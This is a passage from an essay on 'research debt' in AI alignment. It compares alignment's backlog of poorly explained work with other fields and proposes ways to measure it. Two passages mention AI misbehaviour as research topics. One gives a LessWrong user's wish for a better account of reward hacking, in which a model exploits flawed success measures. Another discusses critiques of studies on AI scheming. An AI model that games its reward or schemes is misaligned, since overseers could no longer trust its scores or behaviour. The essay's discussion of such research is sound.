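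Chu and Evans think that readers who face too many papers fall back on the ones everybody already knows, so good new ideas are less likely to spread. This is an extreme case of what Olah and Carter call noise. The study is observational, and some old papers probably deserve their citations. However, it compares each subject with itself at different sizes, so the result can't be explained simply by large subjects being different from small ones. Alignment produces far fewer than 100,000 papers a year, but its readers also have to find relevant work in machine learning, a very large field.

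Software engineering gives a rough idea of how slowly an established field synthesizes its research. In *SE Research is a Complex Ecosystem*, Shaw, Maher and Webster (2026) counted over 600 papers in the field's main journals in 2025. *Computing Surveys*, the usual place for review articles, published five on software engineering and seven more that arguably belonged to it. That is at least 50 new papers for every survey. The count leaves out hundreds of conference papers, as well as any surveys published elsewhere, which would lower the ratio. Shaw and her co-authors blame a loop in which universities count publications, candidates write more of them, and researchers are too busy writing papers to combine their results into larger theories. New doctoral students then learn to think of this as normal science. They also report that many colleagues regard surveys as second-rate for a career.

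Some mature fields do better because they maintain a shared reference. Since 2005, mathematicians have contributed to the Stacks Project, an open reference on algebraic geometry. Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* describes it as having about 7,654 pages when a company reported checking it by computer. Alignment has nothing comparable. But even the Stacks Project doesn't keep up with new work. Quanta Magazine's *String Theory Inspires a Brilliant, Baffling New Math Proof* (2025) reports on a solution to a major problem in algebraic geometry that used techniques unfamiliar to the people who had worked on the problem.

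These comparisons don't settle whether alignment adds research debt unusually fast for its size. One reason to think it does is that the number of researchers has been growing by roughly a fifth each year, while very few people are employed specifically to explain research. If each researcher keeps writing as much as before and the number of explainers stays the same, the debt will accumulate faster every year.

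### Interpretability and agent foundations

Research debt varies widely between the branches of alignment, which an average for the whole field hides. Mechanistic interpretability, which explains a neural network's behavior by its internal computations, has courses with exercises and software that lets beginners inspect a small model's internals on their first day. In September 2025 Neel Nanda, who led this work at Google DeepMind, published "How To Become A Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher". He advises people to spend at most a month on the basics, then practice on projects of a few days each, and only later attempt something that takes weeks. Newcomers can also find a list of unsolved questions in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which researchers from at least a dozen companies, universities and nonprofits wrote together.

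Agent foundations also has some excellent explanations, such as "Embedded Agency", a 2018 illustrated series by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant about the difficulties of an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. But students have no agreed sequence of exercises after that, and much of the teaching happens in conversation. Alex Altair, who was choosing people for a small new team called Dovetail, told Transformer that it was much easier to take someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. This saves time for the specialty's handful of full-time researchers, but not for newcomers they don't know.

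Agent foundations probably carries much more debt per result than interpretability, partly because of interpretability's tutorials and partly because misunderstandings in agent foundations are harder to detect. Someone who misunderstands a claim about a small network can run the code and find the mistake, but a misunderstanding about a definition of agency may go unnoticed for months. Interpretability also had far more potential readers, so each hour spent explaining it could help more people.

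Interpretability looks worse in how quickly it builds up debt. Its methods go out of fashion quickly, and introductions to them become outdated. Nanda's annotated list of favorite papers from 2022 now opens with a warning that it is out of date and a link to its replacement. Transformer reports that Google DeepMind was pulling back from some of this research only a few years after newcomers had rushed into it. Casper also accused interpretability researchers of renaming old ideas. A field can teach its own members very well and still leave them unaware of work in neighboring fields. Researchers in language processing made that complaint about the newcomers to interpretability, who they said tended to rediscover existing methods.

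### Too little explanation or too little agreement

Some people who think alignment is in a bad state don't blame poor explanations. One commenter replying to Wentworth's "Call For Distillers" suggested that the word distillation belongs to mathematics and the hard sciences, where the standard unit is a result that may be poorly written but is hard to dispute. The commenter saw conceptual alignment as a long-running argument spread over posts, papers and talks, with objections, clarifications and retractions. If that is right, it isn't clear what a distiller should distill, because any summary of the argument becomes another contribution to it.

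In a 2025 exchange on LessWrong, one user complained that alignment had little work that unified earlier research. Another was surprised and said he would have expected distillation to be more neglected in physics. When asked what was missing, the first user said he wanted a better account of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in how developers measure success. He especially wanted to know which kinds of models would do this, and when. Answering that would take new experiments and probably a new theory, so his example mostly showed a need for more research rather than better distillation.

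The comparison with physics has some basis, however. Lucy Keer has asked for research distillation in physics too, and in a comment on Drossbucket she said courses mostly present the mathematics physicists use as "a box of arbitrary tricks". But physicists can at least agree on whether the tricks give the right answer.

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, a post from December 2024, Wentworth later wrote that his hope of a shared paradigm was "basically dead". His diagnosis concerned which researchers stay in the field, not how well they explain their work. He imagined two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice works on a hard problem for a few months, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for another subject. Bob chooses an easier problem and gets results, so he continues and funders support him. Over time the field fills with people like Bob, whether or not their problems matter. Wentworth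 thought that progress on the hard problems required roughly the technical skill of a physicist with a doctorate, and that nothing could replace years of study.

Wentworth assumes that most alignment researchers work on the wrong problems. He said he wouldn't argue for this premise, and many of those researchers would reject it. But his account and the research debt account can both be true. If Alice had been able to read a good explanation of why earlier attempts had failed, she might have found a way to start on the problem, or at least have given up after a week.

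The strongest evidence for the rival diagnosis concerns research on scheming, where the papers are fairly readable. In July 2025, "Lessons from a Chimp", by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, compared this research to attempts in the 1970s to teach sign language to apes. Researchers had reported impressive conversations, but when Herbert Terrace reviewed videotapes of his own chimpanzee, Nim, he found that the animal was often copying signs its teacher had just made. Summerfield and colleagues saw similar weaknesses in the studies of AI: a readiness to attribute human motives, reliance on striking anecdotes, and no strong theory of what scheming is. In a passage that Transformer quotes, they add that a close-knit group whose members already worry about dangerous AI may read too much into ambiguous behavior.

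They took the risk seriously and wanted better experiments, with proper controls and clearer definitions. If they were right about the studies available at the time, distilling those studies would only have made weak evidence more persuasive.

One way to tell the two diagnoses apart is to check whether a good explanation brings people closer to agreement, as it should if they had only misunderstood each other. By the end of their exchange, Thornley and Shah agreed on what the theorems established. Carlsmith's reviewers all read the same careful argument, but their estimates of the risk still ranged from far below 1% to more than 75%. Better prose would not have closed that gap. The report did make the disagreement more specific, because readers could see which of the six claims each reviewer doubted.

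At least some of what people call research debt in alignment is a lack of evidence, which is greatest where the field makes predictions about systems that don't exist yet. People can also mistake research debt for a lack of evidence. Before 2021, it would have been hard to say how much of the dispute over AI risk was real disagreement, because the participants had different arguments in mind. A field may have to reduce some of its research debt before it can find out what it doesn't know.

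### How to measure the difference

No study seems to have measured research debt directly, in alignment or in any mature field. Taking three measurements the same way in alignment and in a mature field would help a lot in judging which carries more.

One measure is the time a newcomer needs to reach the research frontier, but this would be misleading because it mixes the debt with the amount there is to learn. Jones found that the age at first patent barely differed between fields, apparently because people in deeper fields specialize more instead of studying for longer. A better experiment would randomly assign students with similar training to study a recent result, either from the published material alone or with an expert on call. If the first group needed 40 hours before they could solve a new problem with the result, and the second needed 25, the 15-hour difference would estimate how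 much time better explanations could save, or at least how much an expert's could. That saving, as a share of the first group's time (38%), could be compared between an easy field and a hard one.

Comparing how often papers in alignment and in a mature field rediscover earlier ideas would test Casper's charge. Experts from neighboring fields would read a random sample of papers without knowing who wrote them, and look for uncited earlier work with the same central idea. At least two people should judge each match, since Casper's own examples show how easily specialists disagree about whether two ideas are the same. The sample would have to be fairly large, because with 100 papers from each field, the difference between rates of 20% and 10% would barely be statistically significant.

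The last measurement is the share of key results that have an independent explanation, written by somebody other than the original authors. Researchers in each field would first list the results a newcomer most needs, perhaps 50. Others would then look for independent explanations and check with a few readers that they work. The four alignment ideas described earlier all have independent explanations, but we know of these cases partly because somebody tried to explain them, so they can't represent the rest. A result's statement and proof would also need separate scores, since the classification of finite simple groups, for example, would score well for its statement and badly for its proof.

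Repeating this last survey every two years would show whether the field was falling behind. If alignment researchers added ten results to the list and only four older ones gained a good explanation, the debt would have grown, whatever its size at the start. The survey would take much less work than the experiment on students, and two or three people who knew the field could probably do the first one in a few months.
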